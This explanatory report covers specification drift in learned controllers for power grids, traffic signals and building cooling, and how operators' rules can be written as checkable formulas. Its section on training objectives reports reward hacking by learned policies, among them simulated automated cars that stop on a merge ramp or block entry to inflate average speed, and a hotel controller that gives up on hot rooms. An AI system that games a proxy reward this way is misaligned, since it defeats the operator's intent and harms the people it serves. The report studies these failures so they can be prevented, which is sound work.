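# Specification Drift of Learned Control Strategies in Critical Infrastructure

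## Learned controllers and what it means for one to drift from its specification

Specification drift is a growing gap between what a controller does and what the people responsible for it intend. It is mainly a concern for learned controllers, which are control programs whose decision rules come from data or simulated experience rather than from an engineer. Power companies, road authorities and building owners are beginning to use such programs, some to run equipment directly and others to advise the staff who run it. Those staff, or the organisation they work for, are the operator. The operator's specification is a written statement of what the controller must do, must never do and should prefer. A learned controller can depart from its specification on its first day of service, or it can meet the specification at first and depart from it later because the controller, the network around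 it or the rules have changed.

### The control loop

Every controller discussed here is part of a control loop that repeatedly measures something, decides how to respond, and acts on the equipment. On a distribution grid, the part of the electricity network that carries power from substations to homes and businesses, the measured quantity is often voltage. Rooftop solar panels raise it at midday, and evening demand lowers it. Meters report the voltage, the controller decides how the inverters should respond, and the inverters adjust their output. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) concerns a loop of this kind.

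At a signalled junction, detectors register vehicles and the controller chooses which movements get a green light and for how long. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) describes a learned controller that sets green times at one simulated junction, within realistic timing limits.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for hotel cooling. Every five minutes it takes in temperatures, humidity, energy use and valve positions, and computes how far each chilled-water valve should open, from 0 to 100%. So far it has run only in shadow mode, in which it receives live data but the software logs its commands without executing them.

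A learned controller need not take over the whole control loop. Most building equipment runs on PID control, a simple formula that corrects an error according to its present size, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) sorts learned controllers by how they connect to the PID loop. A learned controller may tune the PID formula, replace it, work alongside an optimiser, or choose the target temperatures and schedules that the PID loop then follows. These designs give the learned part different degrees of authority over the same pipes and valves.

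### How training produces a policy

Inside a learned controller is a policy, the function that turns observations into actions. The usual way to obtain one is reinforcement learning. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, describe it as a procedure that takes actions in sequence and improves with experience, without an initial definition of good behaviour. What it has instead is a reward, a number that arrives after each step, and training adjusts the policy to make the total as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less:

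G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here R₀ is the next reward, R₁ is the one after it, and γ is a constant a little below 1. The hotel controller uses γ = 0.98 with five-minute steps. A reward one hour away keeps about 78% of its weight and a reward one day away keeps about 0.3%, so comfort the next day has almost no effect on how the controller sets the valves tonight.

The reward itself, for the hotel's larger air-handling units, is roughly

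R = 0.4 × comfort + 0.6 × energy − cost of moving the valve − cost of holding it open

where the comfort and energy terms are zero at best and negative otherwise. The comfort term is zero while the temperature is within half a degree of its target and reaches its floor at two degrees. A room four degrees too warm thus scores no worse on comfort than a room two degrees too warm. An operator might well disagree, and "Training objectives that lead a controller away from the rules" deals with such proxy objectives, the measurable stand-ins for what the operator wants.

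A small grid example shows the whole procedure. Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, trained a policy to relieve overloaded lines on a simulated network of 14 substations by changing how lines connect inside them. At each five-minute step the policy receives 324 numbers (voltages, power flows, line loadings, switch positions) and gives a probability to each of 112 possible substation configurations. The reward rises as the lines gain spare capacity. Training went in rounds:

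1. Run the current policy through the same difficult week 20 times. The policy draws its actions partly at random, so the runs differ.
2. Keep the five runs with the highest total reward.
3. Adjust the policy so that the actions in those five runs become more probable, and start again.

The average reward levelled off after about 23 rounds. Subramanian and colleagues then tried the policy on 1,000 simulated weeks. The network got through 297 of them when left alone, while the policy produced at least one successful run for 965, with between 14 and 40 attempts at each week. The 965 is a fair score for the tool they were building, which proposes options for a person to check, but not for a controller acting alone, which gets only one attempt.

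By contrast, anyone can read a hand-written rule such as "hold the green while vehicles keep arriving, up to 40 seconds", and an engineer who wants 30 seconds can change the number. A third kind of controller, model predictive control, uses an optimiser with a model of the equipment and a list of limits. At every step it solves for the best sequence of actions within those limits, carries out the first action and then solves again. If a limit changes, the next solution uses the new one.

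A trained policy usually has no such line to edit. The objective is used only during training, and the resulting policy in the grid example is a neural network of roughly 220,000 numbers, none of which represents a rule. Designers can reduce this problem by giving the policy a limit as one of its inputs, or by adding a separate check on its output.

People accept the opacity because learned controllers can perform well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a learned controller at a simulated junction cut average delay by 11–32% across movements, compared with a well-tuned version of the detector-driven signals in use today.

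### What "specification drift" means

The term "specification drift" is more common in software engineering, where it means code departing from its written specification. MITRE's *Inconsistency Between Implementation and Documented Design*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality issues, describes only the mismatch. Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, stresses that drift develops unnoticed because the tests still pass when programmers change the code without updating the document.

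A system and its specification can disagree because the system departs from the specification or because the specification goes out of date. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 21 practitioners who write specifications for AI coding agents, illustrates both cases with the length of a login session. If the specification says 30 minutes and the agent programs 60, that is implementation drift. If the team later decides on 60 but the document still says 30, that is spec decay. An automatic check can reveal that the code and the specification disagree, but a person has to work out which is wrong.

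In this report, specification drift means a growing gap between a learned controller's behaviour and its operators' intentions, whichever has changed. Drift is measured against the intentions because the written specification, though the best evidence of them, can itself depart from them. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) audited a set of computer-checked proofs about a controller that pumps water through two linked tanks. The safety rule originally required the water to stay strictly below each tank's capacity. After a long series of small edits, the rule allowed the water to reach capacity, and the proof checker still accepted the proofs. Sixteen of the 100 original declarations had changed materially, some for good reason, and the main theorem had come to assume three of the four requirements in its own conclusion. Anyone checking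 the controller against the current text would have accepted a completely full tank, which the original rule prohibited.

Gilbert and colleagues use "specification" for the set-up of the training problem, meaning its actions, rewards, observations and states. In this report, the specification is the operator's document, and that set-up is part of the controller's design.

### One junction, four cases

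At a hypothetical junction, a main road crosses a side street next to a school. The signal controller's specification sets two firm limits: nobody who presses the pedestrian button waits more than 90 seconds, and the side-street queue never reaches the tram tracks 80 metres back. Within those limits, the controller should keep vehicle delay low.

The developers trained the traffic-signal policy on vehicle delay alone because their simulator had no pedestrians. On opening day, pedestrians wait 130 seconds in the evening peak. This initial mismatch is not strictly drift, because it existed before the controller was deployed. But an operator who takes no measurements on day one may notice the long waits in month six and mistake them for drift.

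**A changed policy.** Suppose the developers repair that fault and the longest wait falls to 80 seconds. In September the supplier installs a new release, retrained on data from the summer, when the school was mostly closed and few people pressed the button. Under the new policy the longest wait is 110 seconds, although the street and the rules have not changed.

Retraining can be far more frequent than this. The hotel system of Ali and colleagues starts its learning run at 02:00 every night, makes up to 10,000 updates from recorded data and can swap in the new policy without a restart. A penalty keeps each candidate close to the policy in use, but that policy changes with every swap, so the penalty alone cannot stop many small changes from adding up. A separate score compares the candidate with the building's existing control system, which is a steadier reference.

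**A changed network.** The operator goes back to the 80-second policy and freezes it. Then a housing estate opens further up the side street, morning traffic doubles, and the queue reaches the tram tracks. The policy is the same function, but it now receives inputs unlike those in its training data, which engineers call distribution shift. Freezing a policy helps guard against bad releases, but it doesn't prevent distribution shift.

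**Changed rules.** If the city cuts the longest permitted wait from 90 seconds to 60 while the traffic and the policy stay the same, the controller will still produce waits of 80 seconds, which met the old limit but break the new one. The operator probably has to retrain the policy or put a check behind it, whereas a hand-written rule or an optimiser may only need one number edited. This is the reverse of the session-length example, since the program is out of date rather than the document.

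*TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for household robots, using simulated tasks in which something goes wrong partway through. Its categories include drift in the world, in the policy and in the constraints, which match the last three cases at the junction. It has no category for initial mismatch, because every disturbance interrupts a run that had been correct until then.

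### Neighbouring problems

Machine-learning engineers already watch for concept drift, a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the quantity it predicts. The standard alarm is a rising error rate. Specification drift is a different fault, and either can occur without the other. The hotel system has a separate temperature forecaster, but the present version does not use its forecasts in the valve policy's inputs or reward, so the forecasts could get much worse without changing any valve command. At the junction, a perfect traffic forecast would not have shortened anyone's wait after the city changed its limit.

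Operators in a control room can mistake ordinary equipment failure for drift. A broken detector that reports a car on the side street all day will cause a sound policy to set odd green times. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes the two in robots by their remedies: a loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration, while repeated failure on a new object that the camera registers correctly may justify revising the policy. Retraining on the broken detector's data would make the problem worse by building the fault into the policy.

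Unlike drift, an attack involves somebody who intends the bad behaviour. For grid congestion, *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) concentrates on disturbances to a model's input data, on the grounds that the model and its reward sit inside secured computer systems. False data might push a controller outside its rules, just as new housing does, but the operator would then need to shut out the intruder before retraining the controller.

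### Acting and advising

A controller acts when its output goes to the equipment without a person approving each step, and advises when a person decides whether to use that output. A drifted policy that acts can break a rule within one cycle of the loop. Bad advice does harm only if somebody takes it, so the protection depends on how much attention the person gives each suggestion.

Learned controllers that act directly are easiest to find in buildings. RAND, the American research organisation, says AI that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings has begun to come into use in recent years. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares learned control with optimisers in homes. A learned controller also sets variable speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, which is covered in its own section.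 For traffic signals, the two 2026 studies above report simulations, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* lists several remaining obstacles to field use.

On high-voltage grids, AI tools only advise staff. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator, a company that runs a high-voltage network. GridOptions presents evidence for and against a range of options, so that staff weigh them up instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* describes a congestion procedure in which the dispatcher receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and a confidence level, and can then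 accept it, ask for an explanation or look for another action.

Khuhro, an executive at the company that supplied the system, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that AI agents at the California grid operator now check more than 500 next-day outage requests each night in under eight minutes. Human reviewers make the final decisions, and the agents do not operate equipment.

*AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 23% of grid operators reported using AI in daily operations. That figure includes load forecasting, so the share that lets a learned controller switch equipment is at most 23%. The hotel system computes valve commands for 104 cooling and ventilation units, but for now nobody carries them out.

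## Writing operators' rules so that compliance can be checked

The junction in the previous section was easy to judge because its rules included numbers, 90 seconds for a pedestrian and 80 metres for a queue. An operator's real rules are usually messier, spread across national codes, operating manuals, promises to the public and the habits of staff. To check a learned controller for drift, someone must first gather those rules and turn them into statements that a computer can test against recorded behaviour.

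### Making the inventory

Codes are the easiest place to start, because they often state how binding each provision is. FHWA (2023), the US federal highway agency, sorts the provisions of its national manual on road signs and signals into Standards, Guidance and Options, which use "shall", "should" and "may" respectively. NCUTCD, a committee that proposes changes to the manual, recommended that a signal "shall not" skip the interval in which pedestrians finish crossing, except in stated circumstances. Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026), the state's version, uses "should" to limit how long a signal holds back main-road traffic for an emergency vehicle to 1.5 times as long as the vehicle needs to get clear. It uses "may" to let fire-station staff start that sequence by hand.

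In an inventory, a "shall" becomes a hard limit, a "should" becomes a preference and a "may" often becomes an exception. Exceptions matter because without them a monitor would report every fire engine as a violation. For the hypothetical junction, now with the 60-second limit, the inventory might begin like this:

| Rule | Where it comes from | Kind | Owner | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
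| WALK appears within 60 seconds of a button press | City's public promise | Hard limit | Road-safety manager | The button works |
| Side-street queue stops short of the tram tracks | Agreement with the tram company | Hard limit | Tram liaison officer | At most 400 vehicles an hour on the side street |
| Vehicle delay stays low | Operating manual | Preference | Traffic manager | Detectors count correctly |
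| WALK lasts longer when school closes | Staff habit | Preference | Traffic manager | School hours stay the same |
| Fire engines may interrupt normal timing | National manual | Exception | Fire service | The engine's transmitter works |

A rule's owner decides what the rule means when its wording doesn't settle a case, and has the authority to change it. If nobody has that job, the engineers who train the controller end up doing it, often without noticing.

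The last column is there because a rule can stop applying without anyone noticing. Formal specifications commonly pair guarantees about the controller with assumptions about its surroundings. Benjamin explains in *Learning policies for specification updates at runtime* (2020) that the controller has to meet its guarantees only while the assumptions hold. When the new housing estate doubles the traffic, an operator who wrote down "400 vehicles an hour" can see from a traffic count that the assumption no longer holds, perhaps before the queue reaches the tracks.

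Staff habits are the hardest rules to collect. For example, control-room staff may have lengthened the WALK signal at school closing time for years without anyone adding this to the manual. The developers then don't train the controller to do it, and the practice ends when the learned controller takes over, although nobody decided to end it. Interviews and logs of manual overrides can help identify these habits. A change that staff make every weekday at 15:10 is probably an unwritten rule.

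Developers can also keep a policy from learning a custom by leaving out the information the custom relies on. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of automated cars at a four-way stop that consider only their distance from other vehicles. People there also use gaze, hand gestures and horns to settle who goes first. A policy without those inputs can't learn the custom, even with more training.

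Written rules may be least clear in emergencies, when staff need them most. Gilbert and colleagues link the 2016 blackout in South Australia partly to electricity rules whose ambiguity about abnormal conditions led to communication failures between market operators and generators. Hazard analysis, covered in "Testing a controller before it operates equipment", is one way to look for such ambiguities.

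### From a sentence to a formula

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about measured values over time. *RTAMT* (2025), a paper on monitoring software, explains that it extends an older notation for the order of true-or-false events to cover real-valued signals and real-time deadlines. A formula starts from comparisons such as v ≥ 0.95 and joins them with *and*, *or* and *not*. The two main operators for timing are Always[a, b], which means at every moment between a and b, and Eventually[a, b], which means at some moment in that window. Without a window, Always covers the whole record.

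"Voltage stays between 0.95 and 1.05 of nominal" becomes

Always (v ≥ 0.95 and v ≤ 1.05)

where v is the voltage divided by its nominal value. "A pedestrian call is served within 60 seconds" becomes

Always (if call, then Eventually[0, 60 s] walk)

In other words, whenever somebody presses the button, WALK appears at some point in the next 60 seconds. A second press doesn't restart the clock, because the first press keeps its own deadline. But a WALK signal that lasts one second would satisfy this formula, and nobody who made the promise meant that. If people need seven seconds of WALK, the rule should be

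Always (if call, then Eventually[0, 60 s] Always[0, 7 s] walk)

Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers*, found the same kind of gap in a real grid code. Data centres often protect their equipment by disconnecting when the grid voltage sags. In 2024 a single line fault in Virginia disconnected about 1,500 MW of data-centre load at once, which can destabilise the grid further. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has therefore drafted a rule that requires data centres to stay connected and keep drawing a minimum amount of power during sags of limited depth and length. Afterwards they must return to 90% of their "pre-disturbance level" within two seconds.

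The draft doesn't define that level, and an AI training job can make a data centre's power draw swing within seconds. If the draw averages 160 MW but is 200 MW when the fault hits, the target could be 144 MW or 180 MW. The draft also doesn't say how long the recovered draw must last, so a momentary spike might count. Wang and colleagues used the instantaneous draw and added a holding time. They noticed both problems only when they wrote the formula. In a live system, the rule's owner should settle such questions, since the answers change what counts as compliance.

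### The robustness margin

A formula can give more than a yes or no. The robustness margin is a signed number that measures how far behaviour is from breaking a rule. For the voltage rule, the margin at each step is the distance to the nearer limit:

| Voltage | Distance above 0.95 | Distance below 1.05 | Step margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 1.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

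A rule with "always" takes the smallest step margin, so the margin of the whole trace is 0.01. A rule with "eventually" takes the largest, which here would be 0.04. Under the convention in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), a positive margin means the behaviour satisfied the rule, a negative margin means it broke the rule, and zero is inconclusive. If the next reading is 1.06, the margin for the "always" rule drops to −0.01, and no later reading can raise it.

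*Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) describes the margin as the amount of noise a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes. A meter with an error of up to 0.02 therefore can't confirm that this trace complied. The margin can also be measured in time. If WALK appears 52 seconds after a press, the pedestrian rule is met with 8 seconds to spare.

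The margin depends only on the worst moment, so a single reading of 1.06 and a whole day at 1.06 both score −0.01. An operator who wants to tell a brief violation from a lasting one also has to record the duration.

Meters also don't record what happens between readings. In *Safeguarding Learning-based Control for Smart Energy Systems with Sampling Specifications*, Cheng, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2023) tighten the rule until compliance at the sampled moments guarantees compliance in between. In the example, the voltage moved by 0.03 from one reading to the next. If it can never move faster than that, readings between 0.98 and 1.02 guarantee compliance with the original rule. The reading of 1.04 fails the tighter test, even though nobody saw the voltage leave its band.

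A live monitor also has to work from an unfinished record, a problem that *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) addresses. Forty seconds after a button press with no WALK signal, the controller has neither kept nor broken the 60-second rule, so the monitor has to report "undecided" and keep tracking the deadline.

### Where each rule should take effect

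After writing a rule as a formula, the operator still has to choose how to enforce it. The operator can include it in the reward, impose it as a constraint during training, use a runtime guard or leave enforcement to a person.

Preferences usually belong in the reward, because training makes trade-offs. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* describes a reward that weighs throughput against queues and waiting time. *DeCoR* (2026), on street layouts and signals, includes delay terms for both pedestrians and vehicles, with penalties that grow exponentially to discourage extreme waits. What goes into the reward matters a great deal. In the simulations of *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), a learned controller whose goal included pedestrian waiting cut the average pedestrian wait by 75.6% compared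 with a hand-written policy that considered only vehicles. But that is an average, so some pedestrians may still have waited far longer than 60 seconds.

A hard limit makes a poor reward term, because a controller can break it and still score well by earning enough reward elsewhere. Results are also sensitive to the choice of weights. Wang and colleagues tested an existing type of controller, which balances voltage errors against control effort, on the same simulated fault with three different weights on effort. With the lowest weight, the data centre stayed connected. With the middle one it disconnected after about a third of a second, and with the highest it disconnected at once. This is not quite a test of rules as penalties, since the objective included no clause of the ERCOT draft, but no one could have told from the objective beforehand which weights would comply.

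A training constraint keeps the limit separate from the reward. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022) applies a standard method that penalizes breaking each constraint and adjusts the penalty during training. The policy can then learn to perform well within the limit, but what it learns may not carry over to conditions outside its training data.

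Some limits can be built into the controller's design. The signal controller in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* has a fixed order of phases and greens of 15 to 60 seconds, so it cannot produce a five-second green, however badly it is trained. This works for rules about the controller's own actions, but not directly for the tram-track rule, because the queue also depends on how many cars arrive. These particular limits wouldn't guarantee the pedestrian rule either, because someone who presses the button just as a 60-second main-road green begins has to wait 60 seconds plus the yellow and all-red time.

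A runtime guard suits a hard limit that a computer can check before an action takes effect, and it works whether or not the policy has learned the rule ("Limiting a controller's actions while it runs" covers how guards work and their drawbacks). A person suits a rare case that needs judgement and leaves time for it. For example, fire-station staff can start the signal sequence by hand. A voltage sag doesn't leave a person time to decide, since the deeper faults in Wang and colleagues' simulations lasted half a second.

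One rule may need more than one of these. At the junction, it makes sense to have a guard enforce the 60-second limit and also to penalise long waits in the reward, so that the guard rarely has to intervene.

### When two rules cannot both hold

Wang and colleagues also modelled a 200 MW data centre whose equipment was too small for the ERCOT draft. Its power converters have two jobs during a sag. They supply reactive power, which holds up the voltage inside the building, and they carry active power, which the servers use. Each converter's rating limits the two together:

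P² + Q² ≤ S²

Here P is active power, Q is reactive power and S is the rating. More of one leaves less room for the other.

When the grid voltage falls to 0.63 of nominal, the draft requires the data centre to keep drawing 0.63 × 200 = 126 MW. But the reactive power needed to stay connected limits the data centre to 92 MW, so no controller, learned or hand-written, can satisfy both rules.

A priority order gives the controller something definite to do. With connection first and minimum power second, the choice goes like this:

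1. Keep only the actions that hold the internal voltage above the level at which the data centre disconnects.
2. Among those, choose the actions with the best margin on the power rule. The best available is 92 − 126 = −34 MW.
3. If several actions tie, choose the one with the least effort.

Reversing the order would break both rules. The controller would hold the draw at 126 MW, the internal voltage would fall too low, and the protection equipment would disconnect the building, dropping the draw to zero.

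Unlike a weighted sum, a priority order doesn't let any gain on a lower rule offset a violation of a higher one. The risk is that a controller might give up a lot of power for a tiny improvement in voltage. Step 1 avoids this by requiring only that the voltage rule holds, with no credit for extra margin.

Even with a priority order, one rule is still broken, and ERCOT would have to agree to that. Below about 0.62 of nominal, the priority order doesn't help at all, because no action passes step 1. Wang and colleagues calculate that replacing the 25 MVA converters with 38 MVA ones would remove both problems down to 0.50 of nominal, below which the power minimum no longer applies. Capping the computing load before a fault would remove only the conflict, and the data centre would have to run at 32% of its rated draw. An operator who finds such a conflict while writing the rules can still buy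 different equipment.

At the junction, a fire engine might approach when a pedestrian has already waited 50 seconds. A sensible order is to let people already on the crossing finish, then clear the way for the engine, then serve the waiting pedestrian, and consider vehicle delay last. If that pedestrian waits 75 seconds, the log should record both the wait and the fire-engine exception.

### Rules that resist a formula

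Cities also have aims that nobody has put in a single formula. Vlasova, Gonzalez Jimenez and Haidar, in *Are AI-driven cities optimizing for the wrong outcomes?*, warn that optimisers may favour areas with higher demand or better data and so divert resources from districts that already have poor services. They don't measure the effect, but the mechanism is plausible, because a controller that minimises total delay can reduce it most where traffic is heaviest.

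The rule "treat districts fairly" has several possible meanings. If a new controller cuts the average wait from 40 seconds to 30 in one district and from 60 to 48 in another, the gap shrinks from 20 seconds to 18 but the ratio grows from 1.5 to 1.6, so whether fairness has improved depends on the measure. Signal temporal logic can express a limit on either, but the choice between them is political. Vlasova and colleagues describe how Amsterdam brought citizen councils, including disability advocates, into the design of a route planner for people with impaired mobility, which is one way to make such choices publicly.

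Formal rules are still useful here because even a partial specification can be checked. The city can require that no district's average wait exceeds 50 seconds, and a breach is a problem under almost any idea of fairness. However, staff may start to treat a pass as proof of fairness, particularly if the worst-served district has the fewest sensors. The inventory should therefore keep the original sentence next to the formula and name whoever reviews what the formula leaves out.

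### Reward Reports

All these choices need a record that is updated as the system changes. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a six-part document covering who runs the system, what it optimises, whom it affects, how it works, how its developers evaluated it and how its operators will maintain it. Its list of oversight metrics, which operators watch but deliberately leave out of the reward, is especially useful against drift. So is its maintenance plan, which includes scheduled reviews, triggers for extra reviews and a changelog that gives the reason for each revision. In their earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues also ask designers to record the rewards they considered and rejected.

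One of the proposal's examples is an invented case about traffic, though none comes from infrastructure in service. In it, California's transport department runs a learned controller that recommends lanes and acceleration to automated cars near a freeway exit. The reward covers average speed, safe gaps and avoiding collisions. Officials meet the neighbouring cities about every six weeks. In February 2021, when the controller does worse on the road than in simulation, the team lengthens the simulated stretch from 500 to 800 metres and retrains the controller.

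On 1 April officials report that the controller holds back diesel vehicles. They add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but do not change the reward. On 15 May they note a significant fall in diesel traffic at the exit and change nothing. By 12 June residents of a nearby city are complaining about diesel vehicles on their streets, and an emergency meeting sets up a task force.

The changelog helped the fictional officials trace the complaints to the controller, but it hadn't made them act during the previous ten weeks. Even this short example is slightly inconsistent, because one part dates the first record of the diesel problem to version 0.3 and the changelog dates it to version 0.4. A Reward Report is prose, so people have to keep it consistent by hand.

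The trigger for an extra review was also vague, covering any shift that officials considered pressing or significant. They could instead have written a formula, for example one requiring weekly diesel traffic at the exit to stay above 90% of its level before the controller was installed. A drop below that threshold would then have forced a review. "Stopping, correcting and returning a controller to service" covers what to do next.

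## Training objectives that lead a controller away from the rules

The controller in the invented freeway case held back diesel vehicles, although nobody asked it to. Its reward covered average speed, safe gaps and collisions. Slow lorries lower the average speed, so keeping them out of the way may have earned a high reward. Average speed is a typical proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the operator wants. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when a policy earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody intended. It can cause an initial mismatch, and it can also appear later because each retraining searches again for whatever scores best.

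### How maximising a proxy goes wrong

The hotel cooling controller shows how a training objective could lead a controller away from the rules. Its comfort score stops falling once a room is two degrees from its target. If a crowded meeting room is three degrees too warm, and full cooling would still leave it more than two degrees too warm when the meeting ends, then cooling the room would not improve the score during the meeting.

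1. Early in training the policy acts partly at random, so some runs open the valve in this situation and others close it.
2. Both kinds of run get the lowest possible comfort score throughout the meeting. The runs with the valve closed use less energy, so their total reward is higher.
3. Training makes the higher-scoring action more probable.
4. After many rounds, the policy closes the valve on rooms that it cannot rescue in time, and they get hotter still.

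This conclusion is deduced from the formula rather than observed at the hotel. It does not depend on a fault in the training method, which worked as intended with the reward it was given.

### The car that stopped on the ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) deliberately produced the effect in a traffic simulator. Cars on a ramp try to merge onto a busy highway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and a learned policy sets the acceleration of the few automated ones. The policy receives the position and speed of each automated car and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it.

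The intended goal was short commutes without much acceleration. The proxy replaced commute time with the mean speed of all the cars. The two look interchangeable, but some invented numbers show how they can separate. Take 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, everybody slows down and the mean speed is 20 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 19 continue at 25, and the mean over all 20 cars is

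19 × 25 / 20 = 23.75 metres per second

The mean speed is almost a fifth higher, and the person on the ramp never gets to work.

Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes to maximize mean speed, a proxy for the intended goal of short commutes, and then scored each network on that goal. The smaller networks learned to merge the automated cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly. The larger ones learned to stop those cars on the ramp. This raised the mean speed but also the mean commute time, because passengers were stuck in the stopped cars.

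As the networks grew, the score on the intended goal fell sharply at a certain size, a drop that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. They kept 23 merge policies whose quality was clear enough to label, and one of the researchers judged seven of them problematic. The policy chosen as a trustworthy reference had only four hidden units. The 23 policies came from a deliberate sweep over network sizes and were labelled by comparison with one another, so seven in 23 is not a failure rate for traffic controllers.

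In another traffic test, letting the same network set acceleration more finely also lowered its score on the intended goal, while its proxy score hardly changed. Across four simulated domains (traffic, pandemic rules, insulin dosing and a video game), five of the nine faulty proxies led to policies that did badly on the intended goal, and in four of those five cases the transition was sudden. Three of the five proxies were for traffic, including one that measured speed only near the merge.

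Checking whether a proxy rises and falls with the real goal will not catch every bad proxy. It would have caught the speed proxy at the merge, where the correlation was negative. In most of the other cases, the proxy and the goal had a strong positive correlation, yet training still led the controller to behavior on which the two differed.

These 2022 results come from simulations of automated vehicles, not from a traffic system in service. "Detecting drift in service" covers the anomaly detectors that Pan and colleagues also proposed for such policies.

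### A congestion measure that ignores the queue outside

*Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke and colleagues, 2021) identified a weakness in average speed, a measure that researchers were already using to report success. Average speed is a reasonable measure of congestion on a closed circuit with a fixed number of cars, but on an open road, cars join and leave. If the entrance is blocked, the simulator holds new cars outside and leaves them out of the average. An automated car can therefore raise the average by slowing down just after it enters, which keeps others out and clears the road ahead.

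The simulated road had a 600-metre approach to a merge. Demand was 2,000 vehicles an hour on the highway and 200 on the ramp, and one in ten highway vehicles was automated.

| Reward used in training | Average speed (m/s) | Vehicles entering per hour | Vehicles leaving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simulated human drivers) | 7.27 | 1,725 | 1,558 |
| Average speed | 19.34 | 1,408 | 1,379 |
| Outflow | 16.21 | 1,865 | 1,804 |

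The second row has the highest average speed, but the road carries 11% fewer vehicles than with human drivers. Cui and colleagues recommend using outflow, the number of vehicles that leave the network per hour, because a policy that keeps vehicles from entering eventually reduces the number that leave.

A policy trained to maximize outflow could keep a few ramp drivers waiting for a very long time with little loss of reward, because only 200 of the 2,200 vehicles arriving each hour use the ramp. A limit on the longest delay would have to be a separate rule.

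Cui and colleagues also tried a version in which each automated car received its own reward. They could not use outflow as that reward, because a car has already left by the time its departure counts. When they used the network's average speed instead, outflow fell to 271 vehicles an hour. A car received reward only while it was on the road, so some cars stopped and let the merging traffic pass at full speed. Adding a bonus of 20 for leaving raised outflow to 1,745.

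*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a paper on unexpected solutions found by AI, divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the training environment has a loophole. Developers fix a flawed reward by changing it and a loophole by repairing the simulator. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. The merge illustrates this, since the developers could either reward outflow instead or count the cars waiting outside as stationary.

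### Rewarding the goal itself

Rewarding a controller for the real goal can achieve that goal less well than rewarding a proxy. *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control* (Schumacher, Adriano and Giese, 2023) describes an example in which the goal was to reduce carbon dioxide emissions at a simulated junction. Every five seconds, the policy chose which of two directions had a green light. A policy trained with the emission rate as its reward improved during the first simulated hour and then stopped improving. A policy trained with average speed as its reward ended up with lower emissions.

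Emissions depend on many things that the signals don't control, so it is hard to determine during training which green light reduced them. Schumacher and colleagues conclude that a controller must be able to improve its reward through training, and that improving the reward must bring the real goal closer. The emission reward met the second condition but not the first.

When the policy was rewarded for less braking, emissions tended to rise as the reward improved. The researchers measured the rank correlation between each reward and emissions over training, where −1 means that emissions always fell as the reward rose. The correlation was −0.83 for the speed reward but +0.51 for the braking reward. One possible reason is that a car idling in a long queue produces emissions but does no braking.

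The results of mixing rewards followed no obvious pattern. Queue length alone was a mediocre reward and braking alone was a bad one, yet an equal mix of the two gave the best results. Queue length mixed with speed worked only when the weight on queue length was close to zero. Schumacher and colleagues could explain these results afterwards but had no way to predict them.

### Comfort, energy and a misplaced division

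Building controllers usually trade comfort against energy use. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) calculates its comfort penalty by adding up how many degrees each of eight zones is outside the range of 20–26°C. The penalty keeps growing as a room gets hotter, so it avoids the incentive in the hotel example to give up on a hot room. But one zone at 30°C receives the same penalty as eight zones at 26.5°C, even though a rule that no room may exceed 28°C would forbid the first case and allow the second.

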